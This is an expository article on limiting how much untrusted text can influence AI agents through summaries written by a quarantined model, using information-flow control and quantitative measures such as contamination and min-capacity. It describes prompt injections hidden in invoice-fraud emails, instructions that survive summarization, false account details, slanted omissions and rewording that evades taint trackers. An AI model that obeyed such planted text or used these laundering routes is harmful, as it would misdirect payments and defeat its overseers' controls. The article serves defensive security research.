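# Bounding untrusted influence in summaries written by AI agents

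## How untrusted text reaches an agent through a summary

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a mail search, a web browser or a payment system. Much of the text those tools return comes from outsiders, some of whom are attackers. Designers therefore often split the work between two models. One reads the outside text and writes a summary, and the other, which holds the permissions, reads only the summary. An attacker can still influence the second model, because the summary depends on what the attacker wrote. Researchers look for limits on this influence that hold whatever the attacker writes, drawing on information theory, information-flow control (the branch of computer security that tracks where data goes) and experiments with working agents.

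### The agent loop and its attacker

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the usual agent loop. An application sends the model the conversation so far, with a list of tools and their parameters. The model either answers the user, which ends the loop, or requests a call to one tool with particular arguments. Ordinary software parses the request, decides whether to carry it out, appends the tool's result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

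The user's request, the developer's instructions and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stream of tokens, or word pieces. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls this the "original sin" of language models and adds that no known method reliably makes a model follow instructions in one part of the stream while ignoring them in another. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting text in data so that a model treats it as an instruction.

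The attacker in this setting can write or change emails, web pages, documents and other material that tools fetch, but cannot alter the agent's code, the model's weights or the user's words. Costa and colleagues make these assumptions and also let the attacker observe the effects of some tool calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, starts from the same attacker but assumes nothing about the model's resistance to manipulation. That is a safer starting point for a bound, because a bound that depends on the model resisting an attack gives no assurance once an attack works. The assumption that the attacker cannot alter the user's words can also fail, since text that a user pastes from a web page arrives as the user's own.

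### A supplier's email thread

A company might use two models to pay its suppliers. The first is a quarantined model, meaning one that reads untrusted text but has no tools or permissions. It reads an email thread with a supplier and writes a one-paragraph summary. The second is a payment agent, which can move money and acts on the summary without ever seeing the thread. The quarantined model works in a tainted context, an input that contains text an attacker could have written or changed. The payment agent works in a clean context, which means only that it has read no untrusted text directly.

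Suppose an accurate summary would report a $48,000 invoice, due on Friday and payable to the account on file, and mention that the buyer's warehouse disputes part of the delivery. An attacker might take over the supplier's mailbox, or send a message with forged earlier messages quoted beneath it, to get the money sent to another account or paid before anyone settles the dispute.

Criminals already hide instructions for AI agents in fraudulent emails. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that the email-security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The messages impersonated a cybersecurity company, carried invoices of about $88,000, offered a 10% discount that would soon expire, and included fabricated reply chains. They also contained an instruction for email agents, written in white one-pixel type and in invisible Unicode characters.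 Two weeks earlier, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) had reported that another security firm, Barracuda, found hidden instructions in phishing emails.

### Integrity labels and taint tracking

Information-flow control attaches an integrity label to each piece of data, a mark that records who could have influenced it. The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with the order T ⊑ U: trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. Computer scientists call this ordered pair the two-point lattice. When a computation combines several inputs, its output takes their join, the lowest label that is at or above all of them:

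T ⊔ T = T,  T ⊔ U = U,  U ⊔ U = U.

If any input is untrusted, the output is untrusted. A finer scheme labels each piece of data with the set of people who could have written it, and labels the output with the union of its inputs' sets.

Taint tracking applies the join at every step of the agent loop. In the version that Costa and colleagues formalize, a conversation's label is the join of all its messages' labels, and the model's response inherits it. A tool's result inherits the labels of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read. A policy engine outside the model checks the labels before each call. A typical policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the choice of tool and every argument are trusted. Under these rules the user's request is T, the supplier's thread is U, and the summary is T ⊔ U = U. Once the payment agent reads the summary, its conversation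 becomes U and the policy engine refuses the payment. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for this kind of tracking in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The agent updates a label for its context with every tool result.

The label does not depend on the summary's content. A summary of an entirely honest thread gets the label U, and so does one that consists only of the word "yes".

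Trackers are this strict because nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a model's input shaped its output. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption is therefore that the output carries the union of all the input labels. Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, notes that untrusted text can be reworded or can influence a decision, leaving no copied words for a string search to find. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for rewording that removes labels but keeps the meaning. In its example, two paraphrases turn a note about a bug in "Project Titan authentication" into "Improved login security", and a tracker that looks for the project's name no longer finds anything to restrict.

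Recent designs use rules to block that route. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between queries, the quarantined model's output inherits the labels of its inputs and of the program branch in which the model runs. *PerMIT* (2026), a system for agents' long-term memory, keeps summaries untrusted when it stores them. Only endorsement, the deliberate relabeling of untrusted data as trusted, can change their label.

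Strict tracking leads to label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until the tracker marks nearly everything untrusted. *APPA* (2026) gives a formal reason: its rule for combining two streams of data keeps only the readers both allow and the lower of the two trust levels. The label can therefore become more restrictive during an agent's run but never relax. With only two integrity labels, one outside email makes the label untrusted for the rest of the run.

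Costa and colleagues tested a basic GPT-4o agent with and without policy checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The checks reduced the number of successful prompt injections from 152 to zero. In runs without any attack, they also cut the share of completed banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%, and of Slack chat tasks from 93.3% to 20%. Completion of travel tasks did not fall, because the policy allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted conversation. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a stronger one in the same loop would meet most of the same refusals, because they come from the labels.

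*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) mentions one response to label creep, which is to derive more permissive labels from the context. Costa and colleagues describe one such method, which finds the messages that influenced a response, generates the response again from those messages alone, and labels the result accordingly. This helps an agent whose conversation contains an irrelevant untrusted email, but it does little for the payment agent, because its summary is about the thread.

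### What noninterference rules out

Noninterference is the property that changing untrusted inputs changes nothing in trusted outputs. The outputs of language models are random, so the standard version for such systems compares probabilities, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. Write q for the user's request, x and x′ for two possible threads, and S for a trusted output. The condition is then

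Pr[S = s | q, x] = Pr[S = s | q, x′]  for every s, x and x′.

Let S be the summary, and suppose the invoice is for $48,000 in thread x and $52,000 in thread x′. A useful summary gives a different amount for each thread, so the distribution of S differs between x and x′ and the condition fails. Only a text with the same distribution for every possible thread meets the condition, and the payment agent can learn nothing about this thread from such a text.

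Labelling the summary untrusted satisfies the condition for the summary, but the same problem then arises for the payment. If the payment must remain a trusted output, its amount, its payee and the decision to pay must be the same for every thread, as they would be with a standing order.

Costa and colleagues judge full noninterference too restrictive for agents. For secret data, they prove a weaker property that covers direct data flows but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tool calls. Garby and colleagues give computer-checked proofs that a version of noninterference holds for every program in a small language for writing agents. In their version, untrusted input may affect whether a program finishes, but no other trusted result. Their language still includes an explicit endorsement command because real policies need exceptions.

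### Keeping the text away from the planner

Two designs avoid the conflict by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions. Willison (2023) proposed the first in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model, which is the planner, takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and a controller, which is ordinary software, passes things between the two. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, store it as VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarize it. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and reports only that the step is complete. The privileged model then tells the controller to display VAR2 without having read it. Willison allows the planner to see the quarantined model's output only when that model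 has to choose from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that the output is one of them. All other output is withheld because an injection in the untrusted text could make the quarantined model repeat it in the summary.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes a weakness in that pattern. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in the meeting notes, an attacker can plant text in the notes that makes the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model then follows a correct plan but sends the document to the attacker. In CaMeL, the planner writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks the labels before each tool call. One such policy lets an email go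 out only to a trusted address and otherwise asks the user. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues note in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can then alter a variable's value but cannot instruct the planner. However, Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that a program takes, so a skipped assignment can reveal a secret without changing the label. They also report that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

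Both designs suit tasks in which the plan does not depend on the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the supplier's invoice to a colleague is nearly data independent. Deciding whether to pay it while the warehouse disputes the delivery is not, because the planner must learn something from the thread. They count 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as data dependent. Their system, FIDES, can give the planner a restricted answer such as yes or no, whereas the payment agent in the example receives a whole paragraph of free text.

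### Three ways a summary can steer its reader

A summary of untrusted text can carry an instruction that survived summarization, a false claim, or a slanted selection of material. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes related distinctions among injected commands, data that flows where it should not, and manipulated judgment.

An instruction gets through the summary when the quarantined model copies or rewords it, for example as "the supplier requires payment today and asks that nobody phone to confirm". The payment agent reads this in a context its designers consider clean, and may well comply. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) found that a planted constraint in a summary steered a fresh coding agent in 92% of cases, compared with 98% for a constraint the user had stated.

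Untrusted text can mislead an agent with a false fact, without containing any instructions. For example, the summary may report that the supplier has changed banks and give a new account number. The quarantined model may have made no error, since the thread did contain that number, and a filter that searches for instructions would find none. Fraudsters use the same method on people. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, reports a campaign of more than a million messages with fabricated threads, in which a fake chief executive told accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, describes a fake thread that misled an AI summarizer. A CaMeL-style policy can block a payment to an unknown account, but it helps less against a false statement that the warehouse has withdrawn its complaint,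 because that statement affects the decision to pay without changing the payee.

In a slanted selection every sentence can be true. The attacker fills the thread with accurate reminders of earlier late payments, and the summary dwells on them and drops the dispute. Qu and colleagues state a condition that would exclude this:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

Here q is the user's request, d is the untrusted data, J is the agent's decision, and δ is any added content that would not change a correct reasoner's answer. One of their examples is a paper under review that contains a sentence about how highly leading experts regard it. They write that CaMeL does not enforce the condition, because a biased review need not involve any unauthorized tool call. The condition does not cover every false fact, since a forged account number can change the answer that even a careful reader would draw from the thread.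 In the extreme case of selection, the summary omits everything. Costa and colleagues mention an email that instructs the quarantined model to write an empty summary. If the model complies, the injection succeeds even though no instruction reaches the second agent.

All of these summaries get the same binary label as a harmless one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that such labels are easy to reason about but discard the ordering that finer rules need. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels instead, which would record how much information an output carries about each labelled input. A policy could then accept a summary only if the supplier's thread has little influence on it. This requires a numerical estimate of that influence, and the estimate must hold whatever the attacker writes in the thread.

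## Measuring influence in bits

Since a useful summary cannot satisfy noninterference, researchers have looked for weaker conditions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. The agent is secure relative to the reference agent if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. Quantitative information flow, a field that began with the study of leaked secrets, instead measures influence in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

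### The summarizer as a channel

A channel is a table that gives the probability of each output for each input. In the supplier example, the input x is the text the attacker contributes to the thread, and the output y is the summary. Everything else the quarantined model reads stays fixed: the developer's instructions, the request for a summary and the messages that honest people wrote. The table has one row for each text the attacker could write, and each row lists the probability p(y | x) of every possible summary. A model that always picks the most likely next token gives a deterministic channel, where each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A model that samples its tokens spreads the probability in each row over many summaries.

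The honest messages count as trusted input here because of who wrote them. A taint tracker labels the whole thread U, but a researcher who plants the attack text in a test can distinguish it from the honest messages.

Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to describe a random outcome:

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once someone has seen Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

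I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Suppose the attacker picks one of four equally likely texts, X, and the summary, Y, is a single word, "pay" for one of the texts and "hold" for the other three. Before reading the summary, an observer's uncertainty about the text is H(X) = 2 bits. The word "pay" identifies the text, while "hold" leaves three possible texts and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 1.189 bits, so the mutual information is about 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits. Because mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, it also measures how far the attacker's choice of text determines the word.

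### Contamination

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, apply this idea to untrusted data. They define contamination as the amount of information that a user learns about untrusted inputs by observing trusted inputs and outputs. Averaged over all runs, it is

C = I(U_in; T_out | T_in),

where U_in is the untrusted input, T_out the trusted output and T_in the trusted input. For the payment agent these are the attacker's text, the summary and the rest of what the quarantined model read. Unlike a taint label, contamination is a quantity, and a designer could accept a small amount of it.

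The condition on T_in matters, as one of their examples shows. A program takes a trusted bit and an untrusted bit, both fair coin flips, and outputs their exclusive or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The output on its own is a fair coin flip whatever the attacker chose, so the plain mutual information I(U_in; T_out) is zero. But anyone who knows the trusted bit can recover the attacker's bit from the output, so the contamination is 1 bit. An attack text that reverses whatever the honest messages imply about the dispute would have the same effect on a summary.

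Plain mutual information can also overestimate the attacker's influence. Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, in *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*, describe a case in which the untrusted input is always a copy of the trusted input, and the program outputs the trusted input. The output matches the untrusted input perfectly, although the attacker has had no effect on the output. This is a realistic worry for email, since an attacker who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can read the honest messages and tailor new text to them.

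Clark and colleagues had earlier defined the leakage of secrets as I(S_in; P_out | P_in), where S stands for secret and P for public. Replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted" gives the formula for contamination. Computer scientists call the two measures duals, following Biba, who first noticed the corresponding symmetry between rules that protect secrets and rules that protect integrity. Because of this duality, researchers can apply more than two decades of work on measuring leaks to contamination.

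The formulas are the same, but the attackers differ. Someone trying to learn a secret does not know it in advance, and so cannot choose inputs that depend on it. Chothia and colleagues show that this independence allows a shortcut for leakage: an analyst can treat the public inputs as extra outputs and compute ordinary mutual information. For contamination the correct identity has a second term,

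I(U_in; T_out | T_in) = I(U_in; T_in, T_out) − I(U_in; T_in),

and an analyst who leaves it out overestimates the contamination whenever the attacker's text depends on the honest messages.

### Suppression

By this formula, an attacker who always sends the same text causes zero contamination, because U_in is already known and the summary can't reduce any uncertainty about it. That text may still remove the warehouse's complaint from every summary. Clarkson and Schneider measure this kind of damage separately as suppression, the amount of correct information that goes missing from an output.

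They define it in two forms. Channel suppression, H(T_in | T_out), is what a receiver still does not know about the trusted inputs after seeing the output. This suits a program that should pass on its input unchanged, but a summary is supposed to leave most of its input out. Program suppression compares the actual output with the output of a correct program, the specification:

PS = H(T_spec | T_impl).

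Here T_spec is the correct output and T_impl is the actual output. The definition requires that the trusted inputs determine a single correct output. A thread can be summarized correctly in more than one way, but the question of whether the warehouse disputes the delivery has one correct answer.

Suppose half of all deliveries are in dispute, and a model that is not under attack never invents a dispute but omits 10% of real ones. When its summary mentions no dispute, the chance that one exists is about 9%. The suppression is 0.24 bits. If an attack text makes the model omit every dispute, the summary gives no information about whether one exists, and the suppression rises to 1 bit. For channel suppression, Clarkson and Schneider define the attacker's share as the highest value the attacker can cause minus the lowest. Here that is 0.76 bits, provided that no attacker text would make the model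 more reliable than it is by itself.

Contamination and suppression can occur together or separately. Clarkson and Schneider give three one-line programs with trusted input t and untrusted input u. A program that outputs the pair (t, u) has contamination but no suppression, because the reader still gets all of t. A program that outputs the exclusive or of t and random noise has suppression but no contamination. A program that outputs the exclusive or of t and u has both, and when t and u are single bits, it has one bit of each.

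Suppression has no counterpart for secrets. Replacing "untrusted" with "secret" and "trusted" with "public" in its definition gives the information that a program's public output fails to reveal about the public output it should have produced. That quantity does not measure how well the program hides its secrets. The later journal version, *Quantification of integrity* (2014), states more cautiously that suppression has no "interesting" dual.

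Suppression measures lost information but not whether the output is true, which is an important limitation for summaries. A model that reported a dispute exactly when there was none would have zero suppression, because a reader who knew about the reversal could undo it. The payment agent does not know about the reversal, so it would be wrong every time.

### Computing the measures for small programs

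Clarkson and Schneider gave definitions and small worked examples. Chothia and colleagues built the first tool to calculate the measures automatically. In their programming language, the programmer marks variables as trusted inputs, untrusted inputs or trusted outputs and gives every input a probability distribution. The tool follows each path through the program and builds a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to the next. A state holds the commands still to run, the current values of the variables and the marked values so far. The final states give the joint probability of every combination of trusted input, untrusted input and trusted output, from which the tool computes both measures.

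One example models the manipulation of Libor, an interest rate that London banks set by averaging their estimates. The true rate is a whole number from 1 to 4, and each of four banks estimates it correctly or is off by one. One bank is corrupt and tries to push the result up or down. The untrusted input is this direction, which is chosen at random, so contamination cannot exceed 1 bit.

| Corrupt bank's strategy | Contamination (bits) | Suppression (bits) |
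|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0 | 0.487 |
| Always reports 1 or 4 | 0.789 | 1.083 |
| Shifts its estimate by one | 0.222 | 0.687 |
| Shifts by one unless that would look suspicious | 0.171 | 0.648 |

Even with no manipulation, the average loses almost half a bit of information about the true rate. The crude strategy gives the corrupt bank most of the control it could have, but Chothia and colleagues calculate that the reported rates then reveal 1.32 of a possible 2 bits about which of the four banks is corrupt. Under the most careful strategy, the rates reveal only 0.108 bits.

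In the error-correction example, a program sends four cells, each 0 or 1, and an error adds 1 to a cell. A receiver who sees a 2 knows that the original was 1 and that an error occurred. Replacing every 2 with a 1 lowers contamination, because less of the error reaches the output. It also raises suppression, because the receiver can no longer tell an original 1 from a corrupted 0. A filter that removes suspicious passages from a model's summary can have the same side effect.

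The tool handles programs with 2¹² states in seconds and programs with 2²² states, about four million, overnight. A two-token summary from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10 billion possible values, or about 2³³, even without counting the model's internal steps.

### Why an average fails against an attacker

Expected contamination depends on a probability distribution over the attacker's texts, and the attacker does not have to follow it. Suppose the quarantined model answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether to pay, and exactly one attacker text in a million changes the answer from "no" to "yes". If every text is equally likely, the answer is "yes" with probability 10⁻⁶. The channel is deterministic, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the answer:

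I(X; Y) = 10⁻⁶ × log₂ 10⁶ + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × log₂ (1 / (1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 0.00002 bits.

By this measure the attacker has almost no influence. But an attacker who finds the special text controls the whole bit, because they can send that text whenever a "yes" is useful and something else otherwise.

Clarkson and Schneider also define contamination for a single run, and suggest that a monitor could check it while a program executes. In the example, this value is close to zero for ordinary texts and about 20 bits for the special one. The output is only one bit, but the value is high because "yes" identifies one text out of a million. It therefore measures how surprising the attacker's text was, and would change if the analyst assumed different probabilities. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the average over runs equals expected contamination if the user has correct beliefs about how the untrusted inputs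 arise. A defender has no reason to expect those beliefs to be correct when an attacker searches for unlikely inputs.

Researchers had met a related problem with secrets. In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, Mestel (2019) recounts an example by Smith in which a system reveals an entire secret, such as a cryptographic key, one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. On average, seven eighths of the entropy remains, which makes the system look safer than it is. Mestel explains that mutual information suits communication engineers, who use a channel many times and care about the long-run rate, but an attacker may need to succeed only once.

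One remedy is to use the channel's Shannon capacity, which is the largest mutual information over all input distributions. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) points out that this measure, unlike the entropy-based ones, does not depend on choosing a distribution. In the one-in-a-million example, the maximum occurs when the attacker sends the special text half the time, and the capacity is 1 bit. But for channels with random outputs, Shannon capacity is still a long-run rate and can understate what an attacker achieves in one attempt.

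### Min-capacity

Min-capacity removes both the assumed distribution and the long-run average:

C_min = log₂ Σ_y maxₓ p(y | x).

The min-capacity is the logarithm of a sum over all possible summaries y, where each y contributes the highest probability that any attacker text gives it. If the attacker's text makes no difference, all rows of the table are identical, which is the noninterference condition for fixed trusted inputs. The maxima then add up to 1 and the min-capacity is zero. Any difference between rows makes the sum larger than 1.

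Suppose a model recommends payment with probability ¾ after one attacker text and ¼ after any other. Across all attacker texts, the highest probability is ¾ for "pay" and ¾ for "hold". These sum to 1.5, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 bits. The Shannon capacity of the same channel is 0.189 bits. Min-capacity is never lower than Shannon capacity. Smith showed that the two are equal for deterministic programs with no other input, according to *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012).

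The name comes from min-entropy, a measure based on the chance of guessing something correctly in one try. Seeing the output of a channel with min-capacity C_min multiplies that chance by at most 2 to the power C_min. Mestel describes a result that extends this limit to any hidden value that affects the output only through the channel's input, which makes it useful against injection. An attacker's bank account number is such a value if the payment agent can learn it only from the summary. Suppose the number has ten digits, all 10¹⁰ possibilities are equally likely, and the summary's min-capacity is 10 bits. The payment agent then gets the attacker's number with probability at most 2¹⁰ / 10¹⁰, about one in ten million, however the attacker words the email. The limit is much weaker if the account is already in the company's records, because the attacker then only needs to point to it. Min-capacity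 also treats all summaries alike, but harm-weighted measures exist for cases where some outputs do more damage than others.

The figure also depends on the trusted inputs. An attacker might have little influence on the summary when the user asks for the invoice amount, but much more when the user asks for "anything important". Mestel studies channels with inputs from two parties and proves that the capacity is the largest value found when the receiving party's input is held fixed. For a summarizer, this means computing the min-capacity for each user request and taking the largest. For the bound to hold for every thread, the maximum must also be taken over the honest messages.

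For a deterministic channel the formula becomes a count. Every p(y | x) is 0 or 1, so the maximum is 1 for a summary that some attacker text can produce and 0 for any other. The sum is the number of reachable outputs:

C_min = log₂ (number of reachable outputs).

Computing capacity is then a counting problem, and *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) starts from this view to analyze programs. Clarkson and Schneider report that Newsome, McCamant and Song used the same logarithm to measure attackers' influence on real software. In the one-in-a-million example, both answers are reachable, so the min-capacity is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. It would still be 1 bit if only one text in a trillion changed the answer.

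### The ceiling for free text

No entry in the table can exceed 1, so the min-capacity cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of permitted outputs. Calculating this bound requires no knowledge of the model. If ordinary software rejects everything except "yes" and "no", a single answer carries at most 1 bit, even when the attacker completely controls the quarantined model. Several answers together can carry more.

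For free text the same calculation gives a far larger number. A summary of 150 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 100,000¹⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ values, and

150 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 2,490 bits.

Allowing shorter summaries as well adds less than a thousandth of a bit. The total is enough for 75 ten-digit account numbers.

The min-capacity is also at most log₂ N if the attacker can write only N different texts, because each summary's highest probability is no larger than the sum of its probabilities over all N texts. An attacker who controls only a 20-token subject line therefore has at most 332 bits of influence. This limit does not help with the supplier's thread, where the attacker can write far more than 150 tokens.

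The 2,490-bit ceiling is usually loose because nearly all sequences of 150 tokens are gibberish that a model summarizing an ordinary thread would almost never write. If only 50 tokens were possible at each position, the ceiling would be 847 bits. Many of the remaining summaries differ only in wording and would lead the payment agent to do the same thing. If that agent can do nothing except make one payment, with a ten-digit account number and an amount in whole cents below $1 million, there are about 10¹⁸ possible payments. The thread's influence on the agent's action is then at most about 60 bits, whatever the summary contains.

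The 60-bit limit follows from the format of a payment, but the 847-bit figure depends on the model behaving well. An attack text can include a string and tell the model to repeat it. Suppose that for every 150-token string, some text makes the model repeat it exactly with probability at least 1%. Each of the 10⁷⁵⁰ maxima in the formula is then at least 0.01, so the min-capacity is at least 2,490 − 6.6, or roughly 2,483 bits, which is within seven bits of the ceiling. Justifying a much lower figure would require evidence that the model resists instructions to copy text.

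The true min-capacity of a language model is hard to compute, mainly because of the maximum over x. A single entry in the table is easy to calculate by running the model on the thread and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the summary's tokens. But the formula requires the best attacker text for each of 10⁷⁵⁰ summaries, and there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Counting reachable outputs instead doesn't help, because the usual last step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero. Under plain sampling, every summary is therefore reachable, and the count gives only the ceiling.

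Attack experiments can establish a lower bound on the capacity but not the upper bound that is needed, because testers may not find the most effective text. Random tests are especially weak, since ten thousand of them would have only about a 1% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million text. *GIF* (2026) instead estimates local influence inside the model and connects its estimates to quantitative information flow.

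### Network flow in ordinary programs

For conventional software, *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity* (McCamant and Ernst, 2008) can give a limit on what the output reveals that is lower than the output's size, without listing every input. It treats a program's execution as a network of pipes running from the secret inputs to the public outputs. Each value the program computes connects to the values computed from it, and each connection has a capacity, the number of bits it can carry. The maximum flow through the network is an upper estimate of how much the outputs reveal about the secret inputs. Because disclosure and contamination are dual, an analyst can replace the secret inputs with untrusted ones to get a limit on their influence.

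A program might read a 32-bit invoice amount, compare it with an approved limit, store the result as one bit and use that bit to choose which of two long sentences to print. A taint tracker would mark the whole printed sentence untrusted. In the network, all information from the invoice reaches the sentence through that one bit, so the flow is at most 1 bit. If the program instead printed the amount twice, the output would contain 64 untrusted bits, but the flow would be 32 bits because both copies come from the same 32-bit input.

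A program can also pass information on without copying it. If it prints one thing when a condition holds and another when it does not, the output reveals the condition. McCamant and Ernst account for this by analyzing the code in advance to find the regions each branch controls, then adding connections from the condition to whatever those regions compute. The method therefore needs code whose branches and operations an analyst can identify. It gives a small number of bits only where the code passes the data through a value that can hold few bits, such as the result of a comparison or a short counter.

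A language model has few such points. It performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every thread, and the thread's wording affects the numbers far more than it affects which code runs. Between layers, a model might pass on 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each for every token, or 65,536 bits. Each token of the summary can carry only 16.6 bits, so the summary is the narrowest point in the network, and the method gives the same 2,490 bits as counting tokens. Rewriting the model's code would not change this result, but restricting its output would. If the quarantined model may return only one of eight codes, the flow is at most 3 bits.

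## Why few bits can still do great harm

Even with a 3-bit limit, one of the quarantined model's eight possible codes may make the payment agent send $48,000, and the attacker only needs to get the model to output that code. How well the limit protects the company depends on what it implies about the probability of the payment.

### From capacity to the probability of harm

Write M for the sum in the formula for min-capacity, so that C_min = log₂ M:

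M = Σ_y maxₓ p(y | x).

The literature has other names for log₂ M, including maximal leakage and Sibson mutual information of order infinity, both of which appear in *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023). Dividing each term of the sum by M gives

q(y) = maxₓ p(y | x) / M.

These numbers are never negative and add up to 1, so q is itself a probability distribution over summaries. It can serve as a reference distribution, against which to compare the summaries that any attacker text produces. Since p(y | x) cannot exceed its own maximum over x,

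p(y | x) ≤ M · q(y)  for every x and y.

Now let B be a set of harmful summaries, such as all those that would make the payment agent pay. Adding up the inequality over B gives

Pr[Y ∈ B | x] ≤ M · q(B).

At 3 bits, M is 8, so no attacker text can make harm more than eight times as likely as it is under q. If q(B) were one in a million, no attack could succeed more than eight times in a million.

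The values of q come from the attacker's best result for each summary, not from how the model behaves on honest threads. Suppose some text makes the model write a harmful summary y* with certainty. Then the maximum for y* is 1, q(y*) is 1/M, and the bound is M × 1/M = 1. Every probability is at most 1, so the bound rules nothing out. This happens whatever the value of M, because M cancels. For any harmful set B, M · q(B) is the sum of the attacker's best probabilities for the summaries in B, and a designer who knew those would not need the capacity.

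No other reference distribution gives a smaller factor. If p(y | x) ≤ K · r(y) for every x and y, then K · r(y) is at least the maximum of p(y | x) over x for each y, and summing over y gives K ≥ M. Statisticians call q the normalized maximum likelihood distribution. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) traces it to Shtarkov's work on data compression, where one code must serve data from any of several possible sources. With q, the penalty for not knowing the source is log₂ M bits for every possible message, and *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) includes a proof that every other distribution has a larger worst-case penalty. Using q to judge attacks on a summarizer adapts those results.

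The model's unattacked behavior would be a more natural reference, but the factor K can then be enormous. If honest threads lead to y* one time in a billion and an attack makes the model produce it every time, K is at least a billion.

### A limit on the number of choices

Capacity does limit how many different outcomes an attacker can choose among. Take N outcomes that exclude one another, such as payments to N different accounts, and let sᵢ be the attacker's best chance of bringing about outcome i. Each sᵢ is at most M times that outcome's probability under q. Those probabilities add up to at most 1, so

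s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N ≤ M.

At 3 bits, an attacker can have eight outcomes available with certainty, or sixteen with a 50% chance each. The earlier limit on getting a ten-digit account number through a summary is also an average over all possible numbers. But even when the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to a small number, one of them can be 1, and an attacker who wants only that outcome can get it every time.

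Below 1 bit, capacity also restricts single outcomes. Let D be the largest difference that switching from one attacker text to another can make to the probability of any event. For two texts x and x′, the sum over y of the larger of p(y | x) and p(y | x′) equals 1 plus the largest difference between them, and M is at least as large as that sum. Therefore

D ≤ M − 1.

In the earlier example of a model that recommends payment with probability ¾ or ¼, M is 1.5 and the two probabilities differ by exactly M − 1, or 0.5. At a capacity of 0.01 bits, no attacker text could change the probability of payment by more than 0.7 percentage points compared with any other text. At 1 bit, M − 1 is 1, so the bound allows any change in the probability.

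It is hard to keep the capacity well below 1 bit and still have a useful summary. The company wants the summary to change when the supplier really does correct an amount or withdraw an invoice, but an attacker who controls the mailbox can write the same words. If the summary reports such a change 99% of the time when the emails contain one and 1% of the time when they don't, M is at least 1.98.

### One bit that pays and one bit that sorts

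Suppose the quarantined model answers yes or no to whether the company should pay the $48,000 invoice now, before anyone settles the warehouse's complaint. Another model in the same system answers yes or no to whether the week's invoices should be listed newest first. In both cases, some attacker text forces a "yes" and other text forces a "no".

The two channels have the same table of probabilities, with one 1 and one 0 in each row. For both, M is 2, and the min-capacity and Shannon capacity are each 1 bit. An attacker who controls the order of the list can waste a few seconds of an accountant's time, while one who controls the payment can cost the company $48,000, or $48 million if the invoice is that large. The formula for capacity uses only the probabilities of the outputs, so the capacity is the same whatever the size of the payment.

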